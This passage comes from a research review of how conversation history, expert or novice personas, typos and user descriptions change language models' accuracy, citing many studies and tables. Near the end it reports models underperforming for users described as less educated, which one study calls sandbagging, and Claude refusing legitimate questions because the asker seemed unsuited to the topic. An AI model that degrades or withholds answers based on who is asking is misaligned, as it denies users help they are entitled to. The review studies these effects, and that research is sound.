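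*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) tested three models on 100-turn conversations about quantities that kept changing, such as budgets and stock. Accuracy fell from about 60% to 10% within twenty turns, although the questions did not get harder. The logical coherence of the replies fell far less. This fits a model that reasons sensibly from a false state better than one that imitates a careless writer, who would probably reason badly too. When a program replaced the conversation with a correct summary of the current state, accuracy was 52 to 59 percentage points higher. The summary also shortened the context and removed the model's earlier replies, so the correct state may not explain all of the improvement.

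In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) put the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own reply. Fourteen open models without reasoning training reached the right answer 64.5% less often, on average, when the error was in their own reply than when it was in the user's message. Copying from the context can't explain this by itself, because the error was identical in both places.

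But the result can also be explained without a persona. An assistant would naturally correct a user who has just claimed that 1 + 1 = 3, but it usually stops after giving its own answer. Tsui attributes the difference to conversational role and doesn't claim that the models recognise authorship. Adding "Wait" after the models' own errors reduced the gap by 89.3%, so the models could correct their mistakes but usually didn't.

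Confusion about the total seems to explain the running-sum results better than an error-prone persona does. The persona explanation would be more plausible if false totals also made a model worse at an unrelated task, such as translating a sentence.

### Why reasoning before answering helps

The Qwen3 models can also run as reasoning models, which developers train with reinforcement learning. When Sinha and colleagues turned the reasoning on, accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier reply was wrong.

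The researchers offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning rewards success at a task, so it may weaken the model's tendency to write the most likely continuation. The software also removes the reasoning from earlier turns, which may lead the model to work on each new turn independently. In the reasoning the researchers inspected, the models did not refer to their earlier replies.

That observation is hard to reconcile with the paper's definition of accuracy. A model that ignores a false total has to add up all the values from the start, which gives −7 in the example instead of the −3 that counts as correct. Sinha and colleagues don't explain how such a model would score well.

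Gemma 3 models still did worse as the history contained more errors, even when prompted to reason step by step. Their earlier reasoning had to stay in the context because they stopped reasoning without it. The Gemma and Qwen models also had different training, so the comparison doesn't show which of the two reasons matters more.

Tsui found that some of the benefit does not require reinforcement learning. Training on as few as 5,306 examples of corrected mistakes reduced the gap between how well a model corrects its own errors and how well it corrects the user's by 76.0%. Words such as "wait" and "however" are common in the training data for reasoning models, but the typical example in ordinary instruction data contains none. A model trained on many corrections may follow a mistake with a correction because that has become the likely continuation.

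Reasoning helps less when the mistake is a failed attempt at the problem the model has to solve. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models incorrect drafts and told them to check each draft before writing a new solution. On hard problems from a 2025 maths competition, one incorrect draft lowered accuracy from 87.5% to 81.7% for GPT-5 and from 51.9% to 18.8% for GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller open model. Accuracy still dropped substantially on most tasks even when the prompt stated that the draft was wrong.

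In a puzzle that asks for a way to make 24 from four numbers, new attempts were closer in structure to the wrong draft than attempts made without a draft, which suggests that the models partly copied its method. Most of the drafts came from other models, so the main results don't measure self-conditioning, but GPT-OSS-20B also became less accurate when it repeatedly revised its own answers. In the running sum, a reasoning model can calculate the new total without using the false replies. A wrong draft is harder to ignore because it contains a ready-made approach to the same problem.

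### Removing mistakes from the history

Gemma 3 12B also became more accurate as Sinha and colleagues left fewer recent turns in its context. Hiding older turns suits a running sum, because the last total contains everything the model needs from the past. It removes earlier errors but also shortens the context, so both may contribute to the improvement.

Models often need little history in ordinary conversations too. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, replaced each of the assistant's earlier replies with a one-sentence summary. They tested four models, and GPT-5, acting as judge, often rated the new replies as good as or better than those written with the full conversation. In one conversation, a user received code for plotting data and then asked for a different method. The model carried over a setting from its old code that caused a bug in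 the new code, but it wrote a correct version when it couldn't see the old code.

Asking models to check themselves was less effective. Sinha and colleagues told models to check the previous total at every turn and recalculate it if necessary. Gemma 3 models that reasoned step by step improved at first, but the extra text filled their context sooner, and their accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 reasoning models barely improved and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes during the check.

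Editing a mistake out of a model's history can even do harm if the mistake's effects remain. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 take over planning tasks in which another model had stored a wrong value. When the researchers changed the history to show that the earlier model had stored the right value, but left the wrong one in place, the share of outstanding values that the new models got right fell from 50% to 44%. A note that pointed out the mistake and gave the correct value raised the share to 66%, compared with 51% for a note with no useful content.

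If the new models had been influenced mainly by how competent the earlier work looked, they should have done better with the history that showed no mistake. They may instead have treated the false record as a sign that the step was finished. Pakhomov and colleagues leave other explanations open, because the note and the rewritten action also differed in position and apparent author.

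## Telling a model that it is an expert or a novice

Bugs, false labels and wrong totals are indirect evidence of a writer's competence, but a prompt can also state it outright, with a line such as "You are an expert physicist". The reasoning behind such prompts is close to author inference. If a model continues text as its likely writer would, naming a more competent writer should produce better text.

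Reynolds and McDonell argued that predicting how GPT-3, a base model, will respond to a prompt requires imagining "virtual human writer(s)". Prompt writers should therefore write text that a person would naturally complete in the desired way. For a thorough and patient explanation, they recommended staging a conversation between a teacher and a student, because those roles already imply these qualities.

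Researchers tested whether describing an expert translator would improve a model's translations. After a French phrase, their prompt read "The masterful French translator flawlessly translates the phrase into English:". They scored the results with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale of 0 to 100. The smaller of two GPT-3 models scored 26.5 with this prompt and 23.5 with a plain one that only labelled the two languages. The larger model scored 32.9 with the expert prompt and 33.3 with the plain one, so describing the translator as masterful made no consistent difference.

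Both prompts did much better than OpenAI's original format without examples, which scored 15.9 and 18.7 when Reynolds and McDonell retested it. With that format, GPT-3 often wrote another French sentence or a row of blanks instead of a translation. The new prompts made it clear that English came next. Most of the gain therefore came from specifying the task, which the plain prompt did without mentioning anyone's skill.

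### Early tests on chat models

Later researchers mostly tested post-trained models, which they could tell what role to play. Salewski, Alaniz and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases*, gave ChatGPT and Vicuna-13B, an open model, multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of exams in 57 subjects. Each prompt asked which answer the model would choose "if you were" a certain person. The models scored highest when that person was an expert in the question's subject, lower for an expert in a related subject, and lowest for an expert in an unrelated field.

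This ranking doesn't show that expert framing helps, because every prompt contained a persona. The closest thing to a control was a set of neutral personas such as "average person", and with ChatGPT these did as well as experts in related subjects. Unrelated experts may have scored low because the wrong persona hurts performance, even if the right one doesn't improve it.

Salewski and colleagues found much larger effects when the persona was a child. They had ChatGPT describe 196 types of car without naming them, and an image model then used the descriptions to identify photographs. Its accuracy was about 4% with descriptions by a "2-year-old" and 54.9% with those by a "20-year-old". In a game of repeated choices between two options with unknown payoffs, Vicuna earned more as its stated age rose from 2 to 20, but not as it rose from 20 to 60. These results suggest that the models imitate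 in detail how people of different ages talk and choose.

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *ExpertPrompting*, had GPT-3.5 write a long description of a suitable expert for each request and then answer as that expert. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the expert's answer in 48.5% of 500 cases and the ordinary answer in 23%. The expert's answers averaged 138 words, compared with 108 for the ordinary ones. A single fixed sentence telling the model to imagine being an expert did not change the length.

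The long descriptions stated a level of skill and also, in effect, outlined a fuller answer. For a request to describe the structure of an atom, the description mentioned protons, neutrons, electron shells, and the electromagnetic and nuclear forces. The expert's answer then explained the forces, which the ordinary answer had left out. *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (2024) tested the method on reasoning problems with definite answers and found that accuracy rose by only 1% on average, which could easily be chance (p = 0.21). The two results are compatible, since a judge can prefer a longer answer that is no more accurate.

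Kong, Zhao and colleagues (2023) reported the most striking early gains in *Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Role-Play Prompting*. They assigned ChatGPT a role in one message, added a reply in which the assistant accepted it, and then asked the question. The table shows accuracy on AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems, and SVAMP, a set of simpler word problems.

| Role | AQuA | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|
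| None | 53.5% | 75.3% |
| Maths teacher | 63.8% | 83.8% |
| Mathematician | 60.2% | 82.3% |
| Police officer | 59.8% | 82.3% |
| Farmer | 59.8% | 82.2% |
| Doctor | 56.3% | 74.4% |
| Writer | 55.5% | 82.0% |
| Careless student | 51.6% | 68.7% |
| Maths rookie | 45.3% | 72.9% |

The order seems to match what author inference predicts, but author inference doesn't easily explain the gains from the police officer and farmer roles. Those roles produced well over half of the maths teacher's gain on AQuA and most of it on SVAMP, although neither job suggests skill at algebra. Kong and colleagues think that playing a role prompts the model to reason in steps, which fits their largest gain. When ChatGPT had to join the last letters of several words, it didn't work in steps by default, and a teacher role raised its accuracy from 23.8% to 84.2%. If they are right, a model that already reasons before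 every answer should benefit much less.

The losses from weak roles are less certain than they look because AQuA has only 254 test questions. ChatGPT got just five fewer right as a careless student than with no role. It got 21 fewer right as a rookie, which is harder to dismiss as chance.

### Larger tests find no general benefit

*When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (Zheng, Pei and colleagues, 2023) compared prompts that assigned a persona with a control prompt that didn't, which Salewski and colleagues had lacked. It tested 162 personas, from lawyers to mothers, on 2,410 MMLU questions with models from four open families. Most personas made no significant difference to accuracy, some lowered it, and none significantly raised it. Personas from the field of the question did slightly better than others.

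Choosing the best persona for each question would have raised accuracy considerably. But choosing the best of almost any 162 varied prompts would do the same, because a model whose answer changes with the prompt will probably be right at least once. The researchers' attempts to predict the best persona in advance often did no better than picking one at random.

They conclude that the effects of personas may be largely random. But the content of a persona does matter, even if it seldom has the effect its user intends. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024), in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, compared 162 personas with 30 paraphrases of "a helpful assistant" and found that results varied more between personas than between paraphrases in all seven models.

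Results were similar with harder questions and newer models. *Playing Pretend* (Basil et al., 2025) tested six models on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. Telling a model that it was an expert in the question's subject generally had no significant effect on accuracy, though Gemini 2.0 Flash was an exception. Telling it that it was an expert in the wrong subject, such as a physicist answering law questions, made little difference but sometimes lowered accuracy. Personas with little knowledge, such as a layperson, a young child or a toddler, often lowered accuracy.

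*Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) reported results slightly more favourable to expert personas. The study tested nine open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on 27 tasks. Models given an expert persona were at least as accurate as with no persona, within the margin of error, on 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the kind of expert. The best result came from Llama 3.1 70B, which improved on 37% of tasks when told it was an expert in the question's specific topic. But with very narrow expert personas, Gemma 2 27B got worse on 22% of tasks, twice as many as it improved on.

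Gemma 2 27B wrote these narrow personas for all nine models after seeing each question. Telling a model that it is an expert in "properties of the ceiling function" also reveals which piece of mathematics the question is about, so a gain could come from that hint rather than from the claim of expertise.

Telling a model its level of education had a small effect in the expected direction. Luz de Araujo and colleagues used six levels, from "uneducated" to graduate education, and each step up raised accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points, or about 3.5 points over the whole range, although the graduate persona didn't fit the pattern. Details with no bearing on competence sometimes had a much larger effect. Giving the model a name or a favourite colour lowered performance by almost 30 points in the worst case. That figure exaggerates the problem because it uses the most harmful of 12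 names or six colours on each task, but such details also did significant harm on average.

### When an expert persona lowers accuracy

Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, found that expert personas made small models less accurate. On MMLU, accuracy fell from 71.6% with no persona to 68.0% with the shortest expert description and 66.3% with the longest. In one example, Mistral-7B was asked for the probability that two dice add up to at least 3. It correctly answered 35/36 with no persona, but miscounted the outcomes with a maths expert persona.

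Expert personas did raise the scores another model gave for writing and for extracting information from text. A "safety monitor" persona raised the share of harmful requests refused on one benchmark from 53.2% to 70.9%. Hu and colleagues suggest that personas strengthen behaviour learned in post-training, such as tone, format and refusal, but interfere with recalling facts learned in pre-training.

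Their results for each model cast some doubt on whether expertise had much to do with the losses. The last column of the table averages over 12 personas, including experts in other fields and a "critic".

| Model | No persona | Matching expert | Average persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7% | 69.0% | 66.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8% | 58.4% | 58.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4% | 46.3% | 49.1% |
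| R1-Llama-8B | 53.1% | 50.5% | 49.5% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 52.6% | 34.4% | 35.1% |

The matching expert always scored within about three points of the average persona, even where both were far below the score with no persona, so the drop came mostly from having a persona at all. Some of the drop may not be a loss of knowledge. As an expert, Llama scored 21.8% on the social science questions, where guessing among four options would give 25%. Losing knowledge alone shouldn't make a model do worse than guessing, so the persona may have changed the format of its answers or biased it towards certain letters.

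The main dissenting study is *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Khan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), which tested 20 models on seven benchmarks with prompts that combined an expert role with an instruction to think step by step. The combination beat both a plain prompt and step-by-step prompting alone in about two-thirds of cases. But the study reports only the best role and wording for each model and benchmark, which favours the method, and it includes no significance tests.

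Their largest gain also looks partly like an effect of answer format. Gemma 3 12B rose from 23.2% to 67.3% on AQuA, where guessing among five options gives 20%. Without any role, the same model solved about 86% of another set of maths problems, so it was probably not guessing on AQuA. More likely, the automatic scoring had often failed to find its answer. When Khan and colleagues told Gemma 2 9B to be a poet, its AQuA score fell from 55.5% to 3.9%, which is too far below chance to be explained by ignorance of algebra alone.

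Khan and colleagues also replaced the word "expert" with "amateur" in their best prompts. Scores fell for all six models on all three benchmarks tested, by 4.5% on average. Replacing "expert" with "top" lowered scores by 2.6% on average, and so did leaving the word out. The researchers had selected the original prompts for their high scores, so almost any change was likely to lower the scores. Only the remaining drop of about 2% can be attributed to the word "amateur" itself.

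### Whether results carry over to other prompts

Conflicting results are less surprising if the effect of a persona depends on the model and the wording. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, studied this with seven pairs of open models, each a base model and a further-trained version. They changed 57 attributes one at a time, such as tolerance for risk, and measured how much the odds between two answers changed. They then calculated how much the further training had strengthened or weakened each attribute's effect.

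In some models, the resulting pattern helped predict answers to new questions, but a pattern borrowed from another pair usually didn't. When the researchers adjusted only the borrowed pattern's overall strength, in 40 of 42 transfers it predicted worse than a single multiplier applied to all attributes. After they reworded the prompts, a newly learned pattern predicted better than the old one in all six pairs tested. Changing only the examples in the prompt often did less harm than rewording it.

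Zhou and colleagues measured opinions and decisions, not accuracy, so their results apply only by analogy to experts and novices. The results suggest that a gain from a phrase on one model doesn't reliably predict a gain on another. The failure to find a general benefit is more robust, because it comes from many personas, models and tasks.

### Why novices do harm and experts seldom help

The simplest explanation is that the model has little room to improve. Post-training rewards correct answers, so the assistant may already write about as well as it can without being called an expert. Similarly, Karvonen's skill vector helped his chess model very little from the normal starting position. A persona also can't supply knowledge that the model lacks. If this explanation is right, expert framing should help mainly when something keeps the model below its best, as when ChatGPT answered without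 working in steps.

A lack of headroom explains why telling a model it is an expert doesn't improve its answers, but not why telling it that it is a novice makes them worse. The obvious candidate explanation for the decline is that the model is following instructions. Someone who tells a model to be a toddler is asking for a toddler's answer, and a model trained to do what users ask will try to give one. By Chen and colleagues' definition, a wrong answer is then not misaligned, because the user asked for it. The car descriptions fit this explanation well, since a model has to describe cars vaguely to imitate a two-year-old well.

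But models play these roles less thoroughly than would be expected if they were simply obeying the prompt. ChatGPT as a maths rookie still solved 45.3% of the algebra problems, more than twice the rate of guessing. Hu and colleagues cite a 2025 benchmark by Kumar and colleagues on which models failed to simulate people with the opposite level of performance. Luz de Araujo and colleagues had models answer with no persona first and then revise the answer in character. Accuracy then followed the stated level of education less closely, even in the largest models. A model fully following the persona could have replaced a correct answer with a wrong one, but the researchers suggest that the first answer anchored the second.

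Author inference could produce the same asymmetry, because claiming to be an expert is weak evidence of being one. In an invented example, 30% of experts call themselves experts, but so do 20% of other writers. If the two groups are the same size, a writer who claims expertise has only a 60% chance of being an expert. If 20% of non-experts call themselves beginners but only 1% of experts do, a writer who claims to be a beginner has a 95% chance of being a non-expert. The example fits chats less well, because the claim there usually comes from the user, who is not the writer of the reply. Still, a lopsided result isn't by itself evidence that the model is obeying the prompt rather than inferring the writer's competence.

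Part of the harm from a novice persona has nothing to do with competence, since names, colours and mismatched expert roles in the prompt can also lower accuracy. A fair test therefore has to compare the novice persona with an irrelevant one as well as with no persona. In Kong and colleagues' experiment, the rookie role scored about 10 points below the worst irrelevant role on AQuA but only 1.5 points below it on SVAMP. Telling a model that it is incompetent probably does some harm of its own, but less than a comparison with no persona suggests.

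Probes could help to separate pretending from inference. Maia-2 still represented threats that its weak moves failed to address. If a model told to be a novice also represents the right answer throughout, the role is changing what it writes without causing a general loss of ability. Obedience and author inference would both remain possible explanations, since either could lead a model to leave out an answer it has found.

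### Stated skill and visible skill

Telling a model that it is an expert is different from giving it text that an expert seems to have written. Expert writing shows skill through its vocabulary, choice of detail and lack of mistakes, and it seldom begins with "You are an expert". A base model trained on such documents has therefore seen far more examples of how skilled writing continues than of what follows a claim of expertise.

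Reynolds and McDonell's translator prompt falls between the two. It is phrased as part of a document rather than as an order to an assistant, but it still only asserts the translator's skill. The reply that Kong and colleagues placed in the assistant's turn is also intermediate, because the model then continues a conversation in which its own earlier turn is written in a teacher's voice. Using this reply raised accuracy on AQuA from 60.2% with a similar one-message prompt to between 61.4% and 63.8%, which is three to nine more correct answers.

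Only the experiments that changed the work itself tested visible skill. These used random chess openings, buggy examples for Codex, insecure functions for Copilot and false labels. An author's name in a source file is closer to a stated claim, and its effect on Copilot was too small to distinguish from chance. Descriptions of the person asking concern the reader of the answer, but *Who's Asking?* (2025) found that models usually became less accurate when the question didn't suit the person described.

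Visible flaws in the prompt have generally had larger and more consistent effects than stated expertise, although copying or confusion could explain many of these effects. Only a few experiments have tested an instruction that conflicts with the surrounding text. The comment asking Codex for correct code and the security reminder in Sun and colleagues' C and C++ projects reduced the influence of nearby bad code but did not remove it. Neither instruction named a persona. A more direct test would pair each role, expert and novice, with both sound and faulty examples from unrelated problems.

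## Typos, informal writing and signs of the user's education

A writer's spelling and phrasing can suggest how competent they are. If models match the apparent competence of a prompt, a badly written question should get a worse answer. But the model could also have misread the question, so a drop in accuracy isn't enough to show that it inferred anything about the writer.

A mistake in a prompt can obscure or change a question's meaning, as when "not" becomes "now", or break a familiar word into unfamiliar tokens. It can also suggest who is asking, perhaps a child, a language learner or someone in a hurry. Only this last effect involves inferring the author. In a chat, that author is the user who will read the reply, not the assistant character who writes it.

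A single word shows what happens to the tokens. Suppose a model's vocabulary contains "translate", "tran", "late" and every single letter. (Real vocabularies are far larger, and each splits words in its own way.)

| Word in the prompt | Tokens the model receives |
|---|---|
| translate | translate |
| tranzlate | tran + z + late |

A person easily reads past this misspelling of "translate". The model receives three tokens instead of one, and one of them, "late", appeared mostly in text about time in its training data. The model has to infer the intended word from the combination of tokens and the surrounding words. This should be easier with misspellings that are common in the training data.

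### Typing errors in twelve languages

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, wrote a program that imitates typing mistakes in 12 languages. It replaces letters with their neighbours on the keyboard, adds or drops letters, and swaps letters typed with different hands. It does not change numbers, so maths problems keep their quantities. The researchers also kept the task instructions free of typos. They tested 18 open models on reading comprehension, exam questions, maths, translation and judging whether one sentence follows from another. One typo for every ten words lowered average scores by 3.7% to 9.9%, depending on the model.

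The details suggest that the models had trouble reading the misspelled text. Zhao and colleagues also tested random typos that ignored the keyboard layout, which people generally judged less natural. With seven typos for every ten words, Gemma 3 4B scored 61.9% on reading comprehension after keyboard typos and 56.2% after random ones. In maths it scored 38.8% and 12.0%, though this gap would be inflated if the random typos also changed numbers. Natural-looking typos are better evidence of a careless human typist, so a model imitating carelessness should have done at least as badly with keyboard typos. The researchers suggest that models handle keyboard typos better because similar mistakes appear in the training text.

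The losses also differed between languages. One typo for every ten words lowered the Qwen models' average score by 17.5% in Bengali but by only 3.3% in French. The Gemma models' English score rose slightly, from 56.4 to 57.5. A typo is presumably about as good a sign of carelessness in Bengali as in French, but models have seen much less Bengali and therefore fewer examples of misspelled Bengali.

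Japanese allows a finer comparison because people type words in Roman letters and software converts them into Japanese script. Typing "sanak" instead of "sanka" ("participation") produces a meaningless string, while typing "sanka" correctly but picking the wrong conversion can produce "oxidation", which sounds the same. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors*, Mibayashi and Ohshima (2026) put such errors into 384 multiple-choice questions, left the answer options unchanged and tested 11 models.

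| Error in the question | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 60.9% |
| Two keys in the wrong order | 56.2% |
| One wrong key | 54.2% |
| Wrong word with the same sound | 60.5% |
| English word typed in Japanese mode | 60.9% |
| Wide versions of Roman letters and digits | 61.0% |

Picking the wrong word is about as careless as hitting the wrong key, but it barely lowered accuracy. In one question, "as of 2024" became "2024 original sin", and the model still answered correctly. Accuracy fell mainly when the error made the original text hard to recover. However, the last three kinds of error can affect only certain words, such as those on a fixed list of homophones, so some questions may have contained few or no such errors.

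Models sometimes notice typos. In *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, Lou and Shin (2026) gave three small OpenAI models 100 law exam questions with a typo every two, three or four words. Accuracy generally fell, and GPT-4.1-nano began several answers with "Likely a typo". A model that notices a typo could judge the writer or just correct the question, and GPT-4.1-nano seems to have been doing the latter.

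### Learners' English and casual instructions

Researchers can avoid most of the information loss that errors cause by putting them in the instruction rather than in the text the model works on. *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (Schmidtová, Bafna et al., 2025) tested six models on three language pairs this way, leaving the sentence to translate and the names of the languages intact. Some instructions imitated the spelling and phrasing of language learners, and others imitated the casual style of people who don't bother to write full sentences.

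They then measured the correlation between translation quality and the prompt's similarity to the original. A correlation near 1 means that quality fell steadily as the errors became more severe, but it doesn't show by how much.

| Errors in the instruction | Example | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Learner's phrasing | "You translate this text to ..." | 0.18 |
| Casual register | "change lang ..." | 0.44 |
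| Spelling | "Tranzlate dhiss from ..." | 0.49 |
| Learner (spelling and phrasing) | | 0.44 |
| Lazy user (spelling and register) | | 0.65 |
| Random wrong characters | | 0.77 |

Awkward phrasing had the weakest relationship with translation quality, even though it is a clear sign of limited English. With one of the four original prompts, the awkward versions tended to produce better translations than the fluent one. Random characters had the strongest relationship, although they reveal little about the writer. This pattern fits better with the model having difficulty reading the instruction than with it judging the writer. The choice of original prompt also mattered more than most realistic errors.

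The translations often stayed much the same. Scores usually fell because a model added unwanted text or used the wrong language, although GPT-4o-mini's lower scores were more likely to reflect worse translations. Models could often translate even when random errors made the instruction illegible to people, probably because a sentence next to the names of two languages makes the task obvious.

As the errors increased, Gemini 2.0 Flash more often explained its choice of words, which may have been a response to the writer. The extra text lowered the automatic scores, but a language learner might have welcomed it. Schmidtová and colleagues don't establish why Gemini added the explanations, and it could equally have done so because the garbled instruction was unclear.

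### Typos, hedging and drama in patient messages

Patients' messages can have the same medical content whether or not they contain typos. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) edited messages from 61 cancer cases and 147 health posts on Reddit. They gave both versions to GPT-4, two Llama 3 models and Palmyra-Med, a model built for medicine. Each model had to decide whether the patient could manage at home, should visit a clinic, or needed further resources such as a laboratory test.

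The table shows results for the decision about managing at home, averaged over the four models and both sets of messages. The last column gives the increase in answers that reduced care.

| Edit to the message | Answers that changed | Increase in reduced care |
|---|---|---|
| Extra white space | 6.4% | 3.6 points |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8% | 3.5 points |
| Typos | 7.0% | 1.0 point (not significant) |
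| Hedging, such as "I think" | 9.8% | 3.0 points |
| Colourful or dramatic language | 12.9% | 6.5 points |

Typos changed about as many answers as extra white space did, and they did not clearly lead the models to recommend less medical care. Almost any edit seems to change 6% or 7% of the answers, so the figure for typos is poor evidence that the models reacted to a careless or less educated patient. MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* describes the results as a 7 to 9 percent increase in advice to self-manage, but that is roughly the share of answers that changed in either direction.

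Hedging and colourful language had larger effects, but it is harder to change tone without changing meaning. Gourabathina and colleagues used Llama 3 8B to rewrite these messages while keeping the clinical details. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), a later benchmark of triage advice, adds doubt to patients' descriptions with words such as "maybe", "a bit" and "a little", but some of these words also change the meaning. A patient who reports "a bit" of chest pain is describing a milder symptom than one who reports chest pain, and a doctor might reasonably respond differently.

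*The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) compares how clinicians and models make the same three decisions about restyled cases, which helps to settle whether the edits matter medically. MIT News reports that the edits did not affect clinicians' accuracy in follow-up work by Gourabathina's group, so the messages probably kept the information a doctor needed. It is still unclear whether the models understood the messages less well or formed an opinion of the patient. Even if they did form an opinion, treating an anxious patient's symptoms as less serious is different from imitating an incompetent writer.

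### Anxiety, politeness and dialect

The tone of a question usually matters less than its content. *Green Shielding* (2026) added a sentence expressing urgency and anxiety to medical exam questions, or rewrote them in the first person. Both edits changed models' performance, but less than changes to content or format did.

Studies of politeness in prompts have had conflicting results. Ziqi Yin and colleagues reported in 2024 that rude prompts often made models perform worse, and that very polite ones did not reliably help. Lou and Shin cite a 2025 study by Dobariya and Kumar in which extra politeness lowered the quality of the output. Lou and Shin attribute the drop to the additional tokens. Author inference makes no clear prediction here, since both experts and beginners can be rude or polite.

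Dialect is a stronger clue to a person's background, but it isn't a sign of low competence. Gourabathina and colleagues cite research showing that language models associate African American English with racial stereotypes. This is evidence that wording alone can change what a model associates with a speaker, but it doesn't show that the model answers the speaker's questions less accurately.

### Users described as less educated

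Researchers can avoid misreadings by leaving the question unchanged and describing the user before it. Perez and colleagues did this in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), comparing "very educated" with "very uneducated" users on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. They reported that models endorsed more misconceptions when the user appeared less educated, and called this sandbagging. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, point out that the earlier study reported no baseline. Without one, it is unclear whether describing the user as uneducated lowered accuracy or describing the user as educated raised it.

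Poole-Dayan and colleagues added a baseline with no user description. They tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B on 817 TruthfulQA questions and 1,000 school-level science questions from SciQ. All three models were significantly less accurate on TruthfulQA when the user was described as less educated than when there was no description. For GPT-4 and Llama 3, the significant losses were on questions chosen to target models' weaknesses in truthfulness, the kind a model would get wrong if it adopted the user's likely beliefs.

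Many of the descriptions stated a person's background and also included bad writing. One astrophysicist's biography contained the words "my English, not so perfect, yes?", and a Texan's was full of dropped letters, so the models could have been responding to the stated education, the style or the caricature. A separate experiment isolated education by keeping the language very similar and the hobbies identical within each pair of descriptions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

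| Model and test | No description | US, educated | US, less educated | Iran, educated | Iran, less educated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 81.0 | 79.9 | 79.1 | 80.4 | 80.2 |
| GPT-4, SciQ | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.2 | 96.0 | 95.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus, TruthfulQA | 78.2 | 76.5 | 74.1 | 77.4 | 66.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus, SciQ | 95.6 | 94.1 | 91.7 | 94.8 | 69.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, TruthfulQA | 44.1 | 48.5 | 45.7 | 48.4 | 50.1 |
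| Llama 3 8B, SciQ | 88.7 | 67.4 | 74.3 | 77.0 | 66.0 |

The user's education made no significant difference to GPT-4's scores. Llama lost at least 11 points on SciQ whenever the prompt described the user, and did worse for the educated American than for the less educated one, so the description itself seems to have disrupted it. Only Claude followed the expected pattern on both tests. Its SciQ score was 25.5 points lower for the less educated Iranian than for the educated one, but the gap for Americans was only 2.4 points. Matching the user's education alone would not produce such different gaps, so nationality must have mattered too.

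Some of Claude's lost accuracy came from refusals. Across the main experiments, it refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when the prompt didn't describe the user. It sometimes said that a topic was outside the user's life experience, even though it answered the same question correctly for others. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings may discourage models from answering when they might mislead someone. They also suggest that raters who know little about a topic may reward answers that confirm what they already believe.

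A few replies look much more like author inference. When asked how to beat inflation, Claude answered as the villager in the description: "In my village, we do not worry about such complicated money matters." The model seems to have continued the user's text instead of replying as an assistant, taking on the user's ignorance as well as their way of speaking. Such replies could also be crude attempts to match the reader's style, but that would not explain why Claude described the village as its own.

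### Askers who don't suit the question

Descriptions other than low education can also lower accuracy. *Who's Asking?* put short self-descriptions before factual questions, kept the wording of the questions the same, and told six models to answer objectively. Some descriptions suited the question, such as a trainee in the relevant science, while others were chosen at random from a large collection.

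One of the largest losses was on PubMedQA, a set of yes, no or maybe questions about biomedical research. Claude 3 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 40.2% to 18.1% with a randomly chosen asker, a loss of 55% of its baseline, while a suitable asker raised it to 47.6%. With a random asker, the model also lost 58% of its baseline on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, but that baseline was only 12.2%. The other five models, most of them newer, lost between 7% and 20% of their baseline on PubMedQA and usually less on the other four tests.

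The researchers then examined 2,000 cases in which the model answered correctly either with a random asker or without one, but not both. In 868 cases, the model responded that it didn't know something, and in 206 it refused because the question seemed irrelevant to the asker. For example, it gave no answer when a professional swimmer asked who invented the hovercraft. In 35 cases, the model took on the asker's identity. It told an orthodontist, for instance, that it couldn't answer a geography question because its own knowledge was focused on dentistry.

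Results were mixed on whether models give experts better answers, as they should if they match the asker's competence. On PubMedQA, Claude 3 Sonnet scored 49.2% for askers with little authority, such as school students, and 44.6% for senior specialists. On GPQA's graduate-level science questions, it scored higher for the specialists, at 37.8% compared with 33.0%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no significant difference between levels of authority on any of the five tests.

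On SimpleQA, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 31.5% to 16.0% for sceptical askers and to 14.5% for credulous ones. Many of the sceptical askers sounded unusually careful, including a medical historian who accepted nothing without primary sources, so the model can't have been matching carelessness on their part. It may have been less likely to give a definite answer to someone who demanded proof.

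### When adjusting to the reader helps

An assistant should take some account of who is asking. *Who's Asking?* distinguishes a reply's wording and complexity, which can reasonably vary with the reader, from its facts, which should not. When the asker had a low reading level, Claude 3.5 Sonnet used simpler language and more examples. A ten-year-old who asks why the sky is blue is better off with a short, true answer they can understand than with the equations for scattered light, even though the short answer leaves things out.

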